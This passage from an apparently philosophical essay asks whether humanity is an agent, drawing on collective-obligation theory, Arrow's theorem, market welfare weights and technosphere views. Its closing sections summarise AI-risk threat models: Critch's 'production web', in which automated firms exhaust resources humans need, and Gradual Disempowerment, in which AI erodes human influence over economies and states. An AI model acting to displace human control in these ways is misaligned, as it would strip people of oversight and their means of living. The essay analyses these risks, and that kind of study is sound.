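The philosopher Bill Wringe thinks Collins's conclusion is wrong even if humanity is not an agent. One of his reasons is that some rights would otherwise have nobody to honour them. If everyone has a right to enough food, someone must be obliged to see that they get it, and often no particular person or state seems to be. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Wringe proposes humanity as the "obligation-bearer of last resort".

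He agrees that someone must be able to respond to a claim about an obligation, but denies that this must be whoever has the obligation. Suppose that very young children at a theatre ought not to make a lot of noise. Telling the children this would be pointless, so we tell their parents. The parents then have a duty to keep their children quiet. This doesn't give them a duty to be quiet themselves, though they may have that duty too. Similarly, humanity could have an obligation to halt climate change while its members are the ones who must respond, by doing whatever is suitably related to that goal. Often this will mean organising themselves so that they can act as one.

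The analogy supports Wringe's view, but it will not persuade people who doubt that toddlers have obligations. They can say that only the parents have a duty in the theatre, just as Collins says that only individuals, companies and states have climate duties.

*Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* addresses a different objection, that humanity cannot have obligations because only agents can do things in the relevant sense. Wringe describes a sinking boat close to shore. The crew could land the passengers who can't swim if everyone who can swim jumped out, but there is no time to set up a procedure and decide. If the swimmers stay put and the others drown, the swimmers can hardly say they had no obligation because they couldn't have saved them. They could have done it together, though no single swimmer could have. This is a good reply to anyone who denies that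 such a group has the ability to act. Collins grants that ability, so she can accept the example and say that each swimmer had a duty to jump.

Some philosophers hold that a group can do something only if its members believe that a particular set of actions would work. Wringe objects in the same paper that people could then shrink a group's obligations by spreading pessimism. If there is a way to halt climate change, persuading everyone that it is hopeless should not release them from having to try. The objection also bears on the belief that nothing can stop a technology.

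In *What Can We Do?*, Wringe (2025) argues that when people could have prevented a harm by forming a suitable collective agent, a kind of collective regret can be appropriate even though no agent that could have prevented it existed at the time. He takes this to suggest that the group had an obligation. But this is weaker evidence than he needs, because the regret might be about what each person failed to do to bring the others together.

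Anne Schwenkenbecher defends a middle position in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (2013). She describes five passers-by who come upon a car crash. None of them could save the driver alone, so two secure the road, one calls an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. She argues that they hold the duty to save the driver jointly, in the way that two people perform a dance together. Neither dancer performs it alone, and the pair does not form a third dancer who does. On her account, the passers-by can hold a duty together without the group being an agent.

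But people can hold a joint duty only if they can act jointly, which requires a shared goal and the belief that others will contribute. If five million people each cut their emissions without thinking about anyone else, Schwenkenbecher counts the result as a sum of individual actions. If the same people belong to a campaign and rely on one another to do their part, they act jointly. The whole population of the Earth has very little chance of doing this, so in 2013 she concluded, against Wringe, that it has no duty to mitigate climate change.

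Schwenkenbecher has since argued, in *Structural Injustice and Massively Shared Obligations*, that much larger, dispersed groups of ordinary citizens can often act collectively by each doing their own part, and can therefore share obligations to address injustice. Yet in a passage that Collins quotes, Schwenkenbecher says that such obligations will often be collective "only in a very weak sense", in that the shared problem determines what each individual ought to do. Collins can accept collective obligations in this weak sense. Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, challenges Collins more directly by questioning whether a group needs a decision-making procedure before it can have duties.

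In practice Collins and Wringe would often give the same advice, since both think that people should act on climate change and that this may involve getting organised. They would disagree about a world in which everybody did all that could reasonably be asked of them, but the planet kept warming because their efforts were poorly coordinated. Wringe could say that humanity had still not met its obligation, whereas Collins would see the warming as a disaster but not as a failure to meet an obligation.

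### Humanity condition by condition

Whether humanity is a group agent depends on whether it has shared knowledge, shared aims, a procedure for making decisions, and control over its parts.

| Condition | What humanity has | What it lacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | Science, and institutions that pool and correct it | A way to settle what humanity believes when people disagree | Partly met |
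| Shared aims | Aims that many people hold separately, such as a liveable climate | An aim that anyone has adopted on humanity's behalf | Barely met |
| A procedure for deciding | Treaties and international bodies for particular problems | A procedure that covers everyone and can take up any question | Met only in fragments |
| Control over its parts | Some influence over states through norms and agreements | The power to make states and companies follow a decision | Mostly unmet |

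Humanity does best on knowledge. Anyone can look up the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and scientists in rival countries agree on how to measure it. But an agent also has to combine its knowledge with its aims to decide what to do. A company that learns its warehouse is flooding can send someone to move the stock. Humanity can learn that the sea is rising, and most people can wish that it weren't, but nobody has the job of working out what humanity should do and acting on it. Humanity also falls short on commitment, the last condition in *Five elements of group agency*, because governments sign climate agreements for their own countries and nobody has the authority to make a promise in humanity's name.

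Nobody in this debate claims that humanity now has a general procedure for making decisions, or firm control over its members. Ord says it struggles to act in concert, Sandberg says it has little autonomy, and Wringe grants for the sake of argument that it is not a collective agent. All three could more or less accept the table. The goal claim requires more of humanity than the table shows, because a civilisation that developed technology to reach its own goals would have to adopt those goals and direct its members towards them.

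Whether humanity still counts as an agent depends largely on what the word means. Ord uses it for anything whose conduct we can usefully assess as a whole. Sandberg treats agency as a matter of degree, so a few treaties and courts give humanity a little of it. Collins requires a commitment to rational unity, which humanity lacks. But suppose a laboratory announced that it had found a cheap way to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. None of these accounts implies that humanity would consider the offer and reply. The laboratory would have nobody to ask for humanity's permission. Some governments would forbid the spraying, and others might start it.

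## Whether individual wishes add up to a collective goal

Humanity has no general procedure for adopting goals, but perhaps we could derive a goal for it from what people want. Voting and markets combine many people's wishes into one outcome, and economists have worked out in some detail when that outcome looks like the choice of a single consistent person.

### Race, regulate or pause

Suppose a population must choose whether to race ahead with a powerful new technology, regulate it, or pause it. People fall into three camps.

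| Camp | Share | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 40% | Race | Regulate | Pause |
| Cautious | 35% | Regulate | Pause | Race |
| Alarmed | 25% | Pause | Race | Regulate |

The alarmed ranking is unusual because it puts the middle option, regulation, last. It might appeal to someone who thinks regulation would reassure the public without removing the danger, and who would want their own country to develop the technology first if nobody was going to pause.

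In this population, 65% prefer racing to regulating, and 75% prefer regulating to pausing. We would expect a person with those two preferences to prefer racing to pausing, but 60% prefer pausing to racing. This circle of majority preferences is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. Each camp's own preferences are consistent, as each director's were in the vote on the chemical plant.

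Whichever policy the population adopts, a majority would prefer a different one, so the order of voting decides the outcome. If people first choose between racing and regulating, racing wins that vote but then loses to pausing. If they first choose between regulating and pausing, the final winner is racing. If they first choose between pausing and racing, the final winner is regulating. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get any of the three policies and truthfully say that a majority voted for it in the final round. An opinion poll on only one pair of policies would show a clear majority but would not reveal that the preferences are circular.

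In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He considered every possible rule for turning individual rankings into a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that such a rule might have to meet:

1. It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
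3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's whatever the others want.
5. The group's preference between two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options.

The last condition is the least obvious. Suppose the population uses a Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Per hundred people, regulating gets 110 points, racing 105 and pausing 85, so regulating wins. Now suppose the cautious camp comes to dislike pausing and ranks it last. Racing rises to 140 points while regulating stays at 110, so racing wins, although nobody has changed how they rank racing against regulating.

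It is debatable whether this counts against the Borda count. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that other options can be relevant. In the American presidential election of 2000, for example, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader might tell us something about how they compared Al Gore with George W. Bush. But a rule that uses this extra information also gives people a reason to lie. In the original vote, if ten of the forty enthusiasts pretended to like regulation least, racing would win by 105 points to 100 for regulating and 95 for pausing. (If all forty tried it, pausing would win.)

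### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that no rule can meet the other four conditions for every possible set of rankings. Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude that the will of the people is an illusion. But the wishes of an actual population may fit together well. If the alarmed camp ranked regulating second instead of last, regulating would beat racing by 60% to 40% and pausing by 75% to 25%, so there would be no circle.

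In that version everyone places the policies on the same scale, from racing through regulating to pausing, and likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences follow this pattern and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always produces a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. List and others have since found evidence that discussion sometimes moves people's preferences closer to this pattern.

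A group could also use more information than rankings. Arrow excluded strength of feeling because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) defend the economist Francis Edgeworth's old suggestion for adding them, which is to measure satisfaction in the smallest differences a person can notice. If that works, the group could give strong preferences more weight than mild ones.

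So we can often build something that deserves to be called a collective preference, but we can build several from the same wishes by using different rules. In the original example, majority voting gives a cycle and the Borda count gives regulation. The three camps would have to agree on a rule before either result could count as what they want together.

### What a market maximises

Markets combine wishes through spending, so people don't have to agree on a voting rule. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply matches demand and everyone is doing the best they can within their budget. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that under standard assumptions such an equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, where utility is a number representing how well someone's preferences are satisfied:

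W = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Each person's weight α is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, which is the extra utility they would get from a little more money. An extra pound usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so the rich get larger weights.

DeLong (2003), in *The Market's Social Welfare Function*, gives a short derivation. Imagine taking a crumb of bread from Jane and giving it to Kim. If the weighted sum is already at its maximum, this tiny change cannot raise it, and neither can the reverse. Jane's weight times her marginal utility of bread must therefore equal Kim's weight times hers. Jane and Kim have also each bought bread up to the point where its marginal utility equals its price times their marginal utility of money. They face the same price, so it cancels out:

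α(Jane) / α(Kim) = Kim's marginal utility of money / Jane's marginal utility of money

A common assumption is that utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. Marginal utility is then one divided by income, which makes the weight proportional to income. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2016) makes the same point about lifetime wealth. If we scale the weights to add up to one, they are income shares.

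Consider an economy of ten people with logarithmic utility and two goods, A and B. One person has 90 units of income and spends 70% of it on A. The other nine share 10 units and spend 10% on A. The rich person spends 63 units on A and the others spend 1 unit between them, so 64% of all spending goes to A. Using income shares as weights gives the same answer:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64

Nine in ten people mainly want B, but the economy mainly produces A. If incomes were equal and tastes unchanged, only 16% of spending would go to A.

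As long as incomes stay fixed, this economy behaves exactly like one shopper who always spends 64% of the budget on A. If A doubles in price, the ten people together buy half as much of it. The group therefore has an as-if goal that none of its members has, since the rich person spends 70% on A and everyone else spends 10%.

DeLong points out that every efficient allocation, meaning one where nobody can gain without somebody losing, maximises some weighted sum of utilities. It is therefore unremarkable that a market maximises something. It is more informative that the market's weights favour people with more money. These weights change when the distribution of wealth changes, so a new inheritance tax could give the economy a different as-if goal without changing anybody's tastes.

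Some economists have used these weights to give policy advice. Stanton's *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (2010) examines climate models used to find the policy that maximizes human welfare. If a model has several regions and counts everyone's utility equally, its best policy moves income from rich regions to poor ones until they are equal, because an extra dollar does more good in a poor region. Many modellers considered this a distraction from the climate, so they added Negishi weights, which make an extra dollar count the same everywhere by giving more weight to welfare in rich regions. The modeller Alan Manne called the weights each region's "dollar voting rights".

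Stanton objects that most people who use the models don't know this assumption is there. Defenders of the assumption could say that a climate model can't redistribute the world's income. Equitable Growth argues that even when redistribution is impossible, a good policy should weigh its effects on each person's utility equally. That seems right, because Negishi's theorem describes what a market does with a given distribution of income and gives no reason to adopt the result as humanity's goal.

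### Where the comparison with one person breaks down

DeLong lists the conditions the result needs, including good information, no firm with power over prices, no increasing returns to scale, and no externalities (effects on people outside a transaction). The thirty commuters show why externalities matter. Their traffic jam doesn't maximize the weighted sum for any set of positive weights, because every term would rise if they all took the bus.

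New technology tends to violate these conditions. Software is expensive to write and almost free to copy, so it has increasing returns. A technology can also help people who never paid for it, or hurt them in an accident. Negishi's result therefore applies better to the market for bread than to the development of technology. As Stanton notes, it also leaves out public goods, because it covers only what individuals consume and firms produce. A pause in developing a technology is one such good, since it applies to everyone and people cannot each buy as much of it as they want.

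Even with private goods, shoppers who are each consistent can look inconsistent as a group. Suppose Ann and Ben have £12 each. Ann always buys six loaves and spends the rest on apples. Ben always buys six apples and spends the rest on bread.

| | Apples £2, loaves £1 | Apples £1, loaves £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 apples, 6 loaves | 0 apples, 6 loaves |
| Ben | 6 apples, 0 loaves | 6 apples, 3 loaves |
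| Together | 9 apples, 6 loaves | 6 apples, 9 loaves |

Together, Ann and Ben buy more apples when apples are expensive. At either set of prices, the basket they bought at the other prices would have cost only £21 of their £24. A single shopper who did this would be contradicting herself, because each time she would be turning down a cheaper basket that she chose the other time. But Ann and Ben each follow a simple rule consistently.

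In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved how general this problem is. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that only three properties of individual demand are sure to carry over to total demand: it changes smoothly as prices change, total spending matches total income, and only relative prices matter. Apart from a technicality about prices close to zero, any pattern of demand with these properties could come from some collection of ordinary consumers. Kirman and Koch showed that this holds even if all the consumers have identical tastes and almost identical incomes.

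The theorem is about what can happen, and demand in real economies may be more consistent. According to Quah's *The Aggregate Weak Axiom in a Financial Economy through Dominant Substitution Effects*, the group will be consistent if incomes don't depend on prices and each person's purchases move in the opposite direction to prices. Ann doesn't meet this condition, because expensive bread leaves her too poor to buy apples even when they are cheap. Kirman reports results in which large differences between people make total demand more regular, because their quirks no longer coincide.

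Kirman criticized the representative individual, an imaginary consumer whom economists use to stand for everyone in an economy. One of his objections is that even when total demand looks like the choices of one consistent person, that person may prefer situation *a* to situation *b* while every real consumer prefers *b* to *a*. Michael Jerison constructed the first numerical example in 1984. In a later example, from *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison 1997), compensating the real consumers for a doubled price takes 56% more total income than compensating the representative would. Gaps this large cannot arise in the economy with goods A and B, because its imaginary shopper divides the budget the same way at every level of income. But Kirman thinks few economists would find the assumptions behind such cases plausible.

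Humanity's actions don't reliably show what it wants. Even if the world's purchases and inventions formed a consistent pattern, everyone might prefer a different one.

Differences in patience can make a group inconsistent over time. Suppose a company's owners can release a product now, for a benefit of 10, or a safer version a year later, for a benefit of 15. Half of them value a benefit a year away at 90% of the same benefit today, and the other half at 30%. The patient owners would always wait, and the impatient ones would always release the first version. If we average their valuations, releasing now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9, so the group releases the product now.

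Now ask them ten years in advance. The impatient owners hardly care about anything so far off, so the patient ones dominate the average and the group plans to wait. When the date arrives, it releases the product after all. It looks like a person who keeps breaking resolutions, yet none of the owners has changed their mind. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, build on their earlier proof that averaging different rates of patience always causes this kind of problem. They go on to show that a group of people with different tastes can rarely have a representative whose utility has the same form as theirs. (This is a stricter requirement than matching the group's purchases, which the imaginary shopper with the 64% rule does.)

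### Does incoherence rule out agency?

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that humanity "lacks a coherent, self-consistent objective function", meaning a single consistent measure of what it is trying to achieve. They are criticising the hope that an advanced AI could act in humanity's best interests. Their argument is roughly this:

1. What benefits some people regularly harms others, as when industrialisation made some regions rich and brought colonial exploitation to others.
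2. By Arrow's theorem, no fair and consistent method can combine people's conflicting preferences into one measure of the common good.
3. People do share the aim that humanity should survive, but this only excludes some outcomes and doesn't help us choose among the rest.
4. So humanity has no coherent objective for an AI to serve.

Some writers argue that humanity has been able to live with its contradictions because change was slow and its effects were often local. They think advanced AI would remove this margin for error.

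The second premise overstates Arrow's result, which applies to rules that use only people's rankings of the options and must work for every possible set of rankings. The third gives too little weight to agreement about what to avoid. People who want different futures can still agree to avoid a disaster, and that might be enough to stop a particular technology. But they will disagree again if they can't tell which technologies would cause it.

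Still, the conclusion is plausible, since people's aims do conflict and they have never settled on a way to combine them. Sornette and colleagues also say that humanity is not a coherent decision-making agent. But incoherence alone doesn't rule out agency, because people are incoherent too, and there would be hardly any agents if agency required perfect consistency. In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock noted in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice* (Econlib) that experiments on whether individuals' preferences avoid circles had given mixed results. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that indifference can be inconsistent even in ordinary perception. Someone may be unable to tell a cup of coffee from one with a few more grains of sugar, or that cup from the next, and yet easily tell the first cup from the fiftieth.

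Buchanan had already objected to Arrow's expectation that groups be as consistent as individuals. He and Tullock argued that we have no reason to expect a group's decisions to serve any particular goal unless we already think of the group as a kind of organism. On this view, a Condorcet cycle is a result that a voting rule can produce when people want different things, not a failure of reason.

What happens after an inconsistency appears matters more for agency than the inconsistency itself. Someone who prefers the beach to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the beach can notice that these preferences are circular, reconsider, and book one holiday. The directors of the chemical company can take another vote. Humanity has no procedure for reconsidering and settling on one policy when governments' policies conflict.

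Consistency would not be enough to make humanity an agent either. The economy with goods A and B is more consistent than most people, because it spends 64% of its income on A whatever the prices are. But nobody in it has chosen that figure or needs to know it. If the rich person gave half the money away, the figure would change even though nobody had reconsidered what the economy should aim for.

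## Civilisation as a system that maintains itself and grows

Some scientists compare civilisation to an organism rather than to a company or a consumer. Civilisation takes in fuel and ore, distributes them, expels waste, replaces worn-out parts and grows. An organism does this without deliberating, so the comparison might explain how technology keeps moving in one direction even though humanity has no procedure for choosing one.

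### Haff's technosphere

The earth scientist Peter Haff writes about the technosphere, which Turner (2024), in *Forms of Agency in the Earth System*, describes as the amalgamation of humans and the things they manufacture. Nobody plans its development for the whole planet. According to *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), it develops as new technologies lead to competition and improvements. Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, argues that people are essential to creating large-scale technology, but that it then operates in a partly autonomous way. He sums this up in six rules:

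1. Inaccessibility: large components of the technosphere cannot directly influence the people within it.
2. Impotence: most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems.
3. Control: nobody can control a technological system that can behave in more ways than they can.
4. Reciprocity: people can interact directly only with systems of their own size.
5. Performance: most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere running.
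6. Provision: the technosphere must give most people surroundings in which they can survive and function.

When demand on a national electricity grid is too high, the operator cannot directly turn off a family's oven. It has to work through things on the family's own scale, such as a bill or a text message. The family can reach a switch and a meter, but switching off one oven makes no noticeable difference to the grid. The parents probably have jobs that help keep some part of the technosphere running, and they could not do those jobs for long without light and heat.

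The rule of impotence is close to the insensitivity claim, and it is hard to dispute for individuals. It doesn't follow that a parliament, or a million customers acting together, would be equally powerless. The rule of control also proves less than it may seem to, because stopping a system can take far fewer kinds of action than steering it. A railway signaller could not drive every train on the line, but can stop them all by turning the signals red.

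Turner reports that researchers are trying to measure the technosphere's mass and the energy and materials that flow through it. The six rules are general principles about how large and small things can affect each other, not measurements. When Haff speaks of the technosphere's metabolism, the flow of energy is literal, but the word also suggests that the flow serves the whole, as digestion serves a cow. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) reports his claim that the technosphere must solve its waste problem to become a proper geological layer. This "must" states a condition for becoming a layer and doesn't imply that the technosphere aims to become one.

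### Heylighen's superorganism

People have compared societies to bodies since at least Aristotle, with the army as the immune system and the government as the brain. Sociologists have largely abandoned the comparison, which is unpopular partly because it seems to reduce individuals to cells of a totalitarian state. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) revives it using a definition of life from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who define a living system as a network of processes that produces its own components. A cell makes the molecules it consists of. In society, people use tools and buildings to raise more people, who make more tools and buildings. The definition does not require reproduction, since a person without children is still alive.

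Heylighen thinks only global society fully meets this definition, because every country and company depends on people, goods or knowledge from outside. He matches parts of society to the organs of an animal. Mines and farms take in raw material, refineries digest it, railways and pipelines circulate it, and chimneys and sewers remove the waste.

Heylighen also describes the market as a control system that nobody runs. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with its setting and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. He sees a similar loop when a shortage raises prices and the higher prices increase supply.

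Economists can measure prices and output, so this loop is more than a metaphor. Its goal is harder to identify than a thermostat's, which anyone can read and change on the dial. The market's supposed goal is to satisfy demand, but no single person or body sets the level of demand, so the market only behaves as if it had a goal. The comparison is even weaker for decisions. An animal running from a fire has to pick one direction, but government, the market and voters, which Heylighen lists among the things that decide for society, can push society in different directions for years.

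Heylighen would accept some of this. He asks how useful it is to model society as an organism, not whether it strictly is one. He also thinks people are more like the cells of a sponge, which can survive separately, than like ants in a nest. *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism* lists a 1995 paper that found it too early to see humanity as a superorganism. But Heylighen expects the likeness to grow as computer networks develop into a "global brain", and he predicts a global consensus about values and standards. Such a consensus would be a real step towards a shared aim, and the prediction, unlike the resemblance between pipelines and arteries, could turn out to be false.

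### Energy and the immature technosphere

Nate Hagens, who worked in finance before he turned to energy and ecology, argues in *Economics for the Future* (2020) that people cooperate in companies and nations to gain a financial surplus, that this surplus depends on energy, and that the energy depends on carbon. He thinks the result, at the scale of the world, is a mindless, energy-hungry superorganism. The hunger is a metaphor, as Hagens concedes by calling the superorganism "mindless". Measured world output and energy use have risen together for most of the industrial era, but they would also do so if there were no superorganism and billions of people simply wanted warmer homes and faster journeys.

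Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, ask whether a planet could be intelligent. They mean that collective knowledge would operate at a planetary scale and be part of how the planet's systems work. They describe four stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Life has only weak effects on the rest of the planet |
| Mature biosphere | Life and the planet strongly shape each other, which may help to keep conditions stable |
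| Immature technosphere (now) | Industry changes the planet strongly, without regard for the health of the civilisation behind it |
| Mature technosphere | A civilisation has deliberately adjusted its effects to keep the whole system stable and productive |

The measurable part of this scheme is chemistry. A high concentration of oxygen can be a sign of a mature biosphere. CFCs, industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer, are a sign of an immature technosphere. Astronomers could in principle look for such signs on other planets. Nobody has measured planetary intelligence, and the University of Rochester describes the paper as a "thought experiment". The only technosphere we know of has not matured, so we cannot tell whether any ever do, although the word "immature" suggests that maturity normally follows, as it does for Ord's adolescent.

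Frank and colleagues call civilisation largely incapable of coherent intelligent behaviour on a planetary scale. They count even the worldwide response to ozone damage as a "nascent" example of such behaviour, because individuals and governments made the decisions.

### Two tests for a goal

Mould on bread also feeds itself and grows, so these similarities don't show that civilisation has goals. Showing that it does requires a test that some systems fail.

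*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a much smaller set of target states, and still does so if something disturbs it on the way. A team building a house is an example. If vandals knock down a wall, the builders put it back up, and the house still ends up matching the blueprint. Rolling billiard balls are not an optimising system, because moving one changes where they come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge.

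Passing the test does not require a mind. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley passes, though only weakly, and so does a tree that grows a new trunk after someone cuts it down. Flint thinks the vast majority of optimising systems have no central mind. He also asks how easily we could give a system a new target. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different place, but generally no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley.

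Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a stricter test. They define agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. One of their examples is a mouse in the middle of a row of three icy squares. It can try to go left or right, and has a 75% chance of ending up where it meant to go and a 25% chance of slipping the other way. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right, and otherwise it is on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

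0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it tries to go left, its chance is only 30%. Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. A mouse that has learned this will try to go left to end up on the right.

A rock that blocks a pipe fails this test, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails, because it would still turn on the heater in a cold room if someone changed the heater to cool the room instead. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

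Kenton and colleagues mention two limitations of their method that matter for civilisation. It wrongly counts two agents as one if they have exactly the same goal, and whether it finds any agents in a system may depend on how finely the system is described.

### World energy use after 2020

In 2020 governments closed borders and told people to stay at home, and world energy use fell by roughly 4%. By 2021 it had passed its 2019 level. This looks like the kind of recovery Flint describes, but energy use had been rising for decades, so it is unclear what it was supposed to return to. Someone testing for a target should say in advance what would count as missing it, such as energy use staying 3% below its old trend for five years.

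One recovery is also weak evidence. The lockdowns left the power stations, cars and aircraft intact, and most people still wanted to travel. A system that recovered after losing a third of its oil supply, or after most people had lost interest in flying, would be much more robust.

The ball in the valley also passes Flint's test, so even if world energy use passes it, we still need to know what caused the recovery. An office worker drives to work again because her employer has reopened. An airline puts on more flights because people want to see their families. A finance minister borrows money to save jobs. Each has an aim, but none of them is trying to restore the world's energy use, and most could not say how much energy the world used.

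The test from Kenton and colleagues is harder to apply, because the world as a whole may seem to pass it. If burning fuel stopped producing heat and motion, people would stop buying it, so world energy use would respond to a change in its effects. But each buyer would be responding for their own reasons, and using a single number for world energy use makes their separate decisions look like one.

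To tell the difference, we need a change that matters a great deal to the whole but very little to each person deciding. Suppose scientists discover that burning fuel does twice as much damage as they thought, spread over everyone on Earth for the next century. A driver suffers almost none of the damage she causes. If only people's private aims are at work, she will buy about as much fuel as before. If civilisation were steering, news of the total damage should reliably lead to new instructions for its parts, as news of a dangerous fault leads a carmaker to recall its cars.

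Climate change is roughly this experiment, and the response has been slow and uneven. The response to CFCs was much stronger, and Turner takes the reduction in emissions as a sign that humanity is beginning to acquire agency. So people can sometimes act for the sake of the whole, but we know this because governments agreed to restrict particular chemicals for that reason. Energy use could recover after a lockdown without any such agreement.

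### Outcomes that survive a change of participants

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes RAAPs as processes that tend to play out the same way whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people in front tend to choose the route, but who is in front may change several times on the way.

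Critch's main example is a story about companies that form what he calls a production web. Software that can manage staff spreads because companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need people, and regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans need to survive. In a second version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In a third, banks automate themselves to avoid being left behind. All three versions end the same way because companies remain under competitive pressure to produce. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who advised Critch on the idea, says that people's roles and the structure of the market explain more of what happens in such cases than the choices of particular firms do.

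Critch wrote all three endings, so their agreement is not evidence about the real world. But the stories suggest an experiment in which we replace a company's chief executive, or even the company, and see whether the outcome changes. If it doesn't, we should look at the rules under which companies compete.

Reaching the restaurant and making the planet uninhabitable are both robust outcomes, but the walkers all intend the first, while none of the companies in the production web intends the second. Critch declines to treat the processes as agents, because he thinks this would cause more confusion than it is worth. He looks instead for the feedback that keeps a process going. To avoid the endings he describes, he would make competition less intense and also make sure that each agent strongly prefers human survival.

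### Objections to treating the whole as an agent

Jonathan Donges and colleagues (2017), in *The Technosphere in Earth System Analysis*, argue that Haff's view leaves people too little agency and conflicts with efforts such as the United Nations' goals for sustainable development, which depend on people being able to change course. This conflict alone does not refute his view, since a discouraging theory may be true. More usefully, they propose modelling people and technologies as networks that shape each other, which lets researchers investigate how much difference human decisions make.

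Turner reports two further objections from social scientists. One is that people can use the technosphere's autonomy to excuse themselves from responsibility. The other is that there is no single "we" behind the technosphere, because a relatively small part of humanity has burned a large share of the fossil fuels. The second objection is stronger because it concerns facts rather than possible misuse of the theory. A graph of world energy use does not show how unequally people use energy, for example when one family has three cars and another cooks over a wood fire.

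Gaian Systems criticises Haff for treating people as "parts" of the technosphere, like the once free-living cells that became parts of animals. The comparison is strained, because people, unlike cells, can organise to change their conditions. *Why we can regain agency and how*, a post on a technosphere blog, calls for a "deflated view" of the concept. It treats finance as a technology that people designed and can redesign. American law lets companies such as Uber go public after years of heavy losses, so investors hoping for profit can keep a loss-making business growing. The post argues that this reinforced private car travel and held back very different approaches to city transport. If so, part of what looks like technology's own momentum comes from financial rules that a legislature could rewrite, although the people who profit from them would probably resist.

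In *Against Agents & Alienation*, Ramsahoye objects to describing any complex system as an agent, including the state as "Leviathan", destructive competition as the demon "Moloch", and civilisation as a superorganism. He accepts that these images help us think about very large systems, but insists that no such agents exist and that we are confusing the images with the systems themselves. He worries that we then see systems made by human action as alien powers. This is a good objection to Moloch, since competition has no beliefs and cannot make a promise, but it is too sweeping about states. A government can gather evidence, adopt a policy and sign a treaty, so a state can be an agent by Pettit's standard even if a superorganism is not.

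### Why large systems have served people

Haff's last two rules are connected. People must keep the technosphere running, and it must keep most of them alive. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what would happen if AI did the work instead. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
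2. They do so partly because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces this labour and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. AI may also be better than people at pursuing the harmful outcomes that these systems already reward.
5. The systems affect one another, so problems in one can make the others worse.
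6. People could therefore permanently lose the power to shape their future, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. To a large extent, people are making things for other people. Someone has money to buy coffee mainly because somebody needs her work. If employers could use AI instead, she would have less to spend, and producers would have less reason to supply her with coffee.

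States also rely on people for taxes, soldiers, officials and a great deal of voluntary compliance, and even autocrats need the public to put up with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights. A state that got most of its money from taxing AI companies would have less reason to respond to what its citizens wanted. Culture has had a similar safeguard because ideas have depended on human followers, so an idea that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an idea going among themselves.

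Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people could move to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may outperform people at almost all mental work. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Employers would also save money because they can copy an AI system instead of spending years training someone, and face fewer rules and taxes when they use AI. People would have less reason to learn skills that they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the shift to AI.

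This might look like prosperity for a long time. People could live well on investments or government payments while having less and less say in what the economy produced. In a worse version, AI companies would bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people could not afford necessities. Nobody would have to plan any of this, and the economy would not need a goal of its own.

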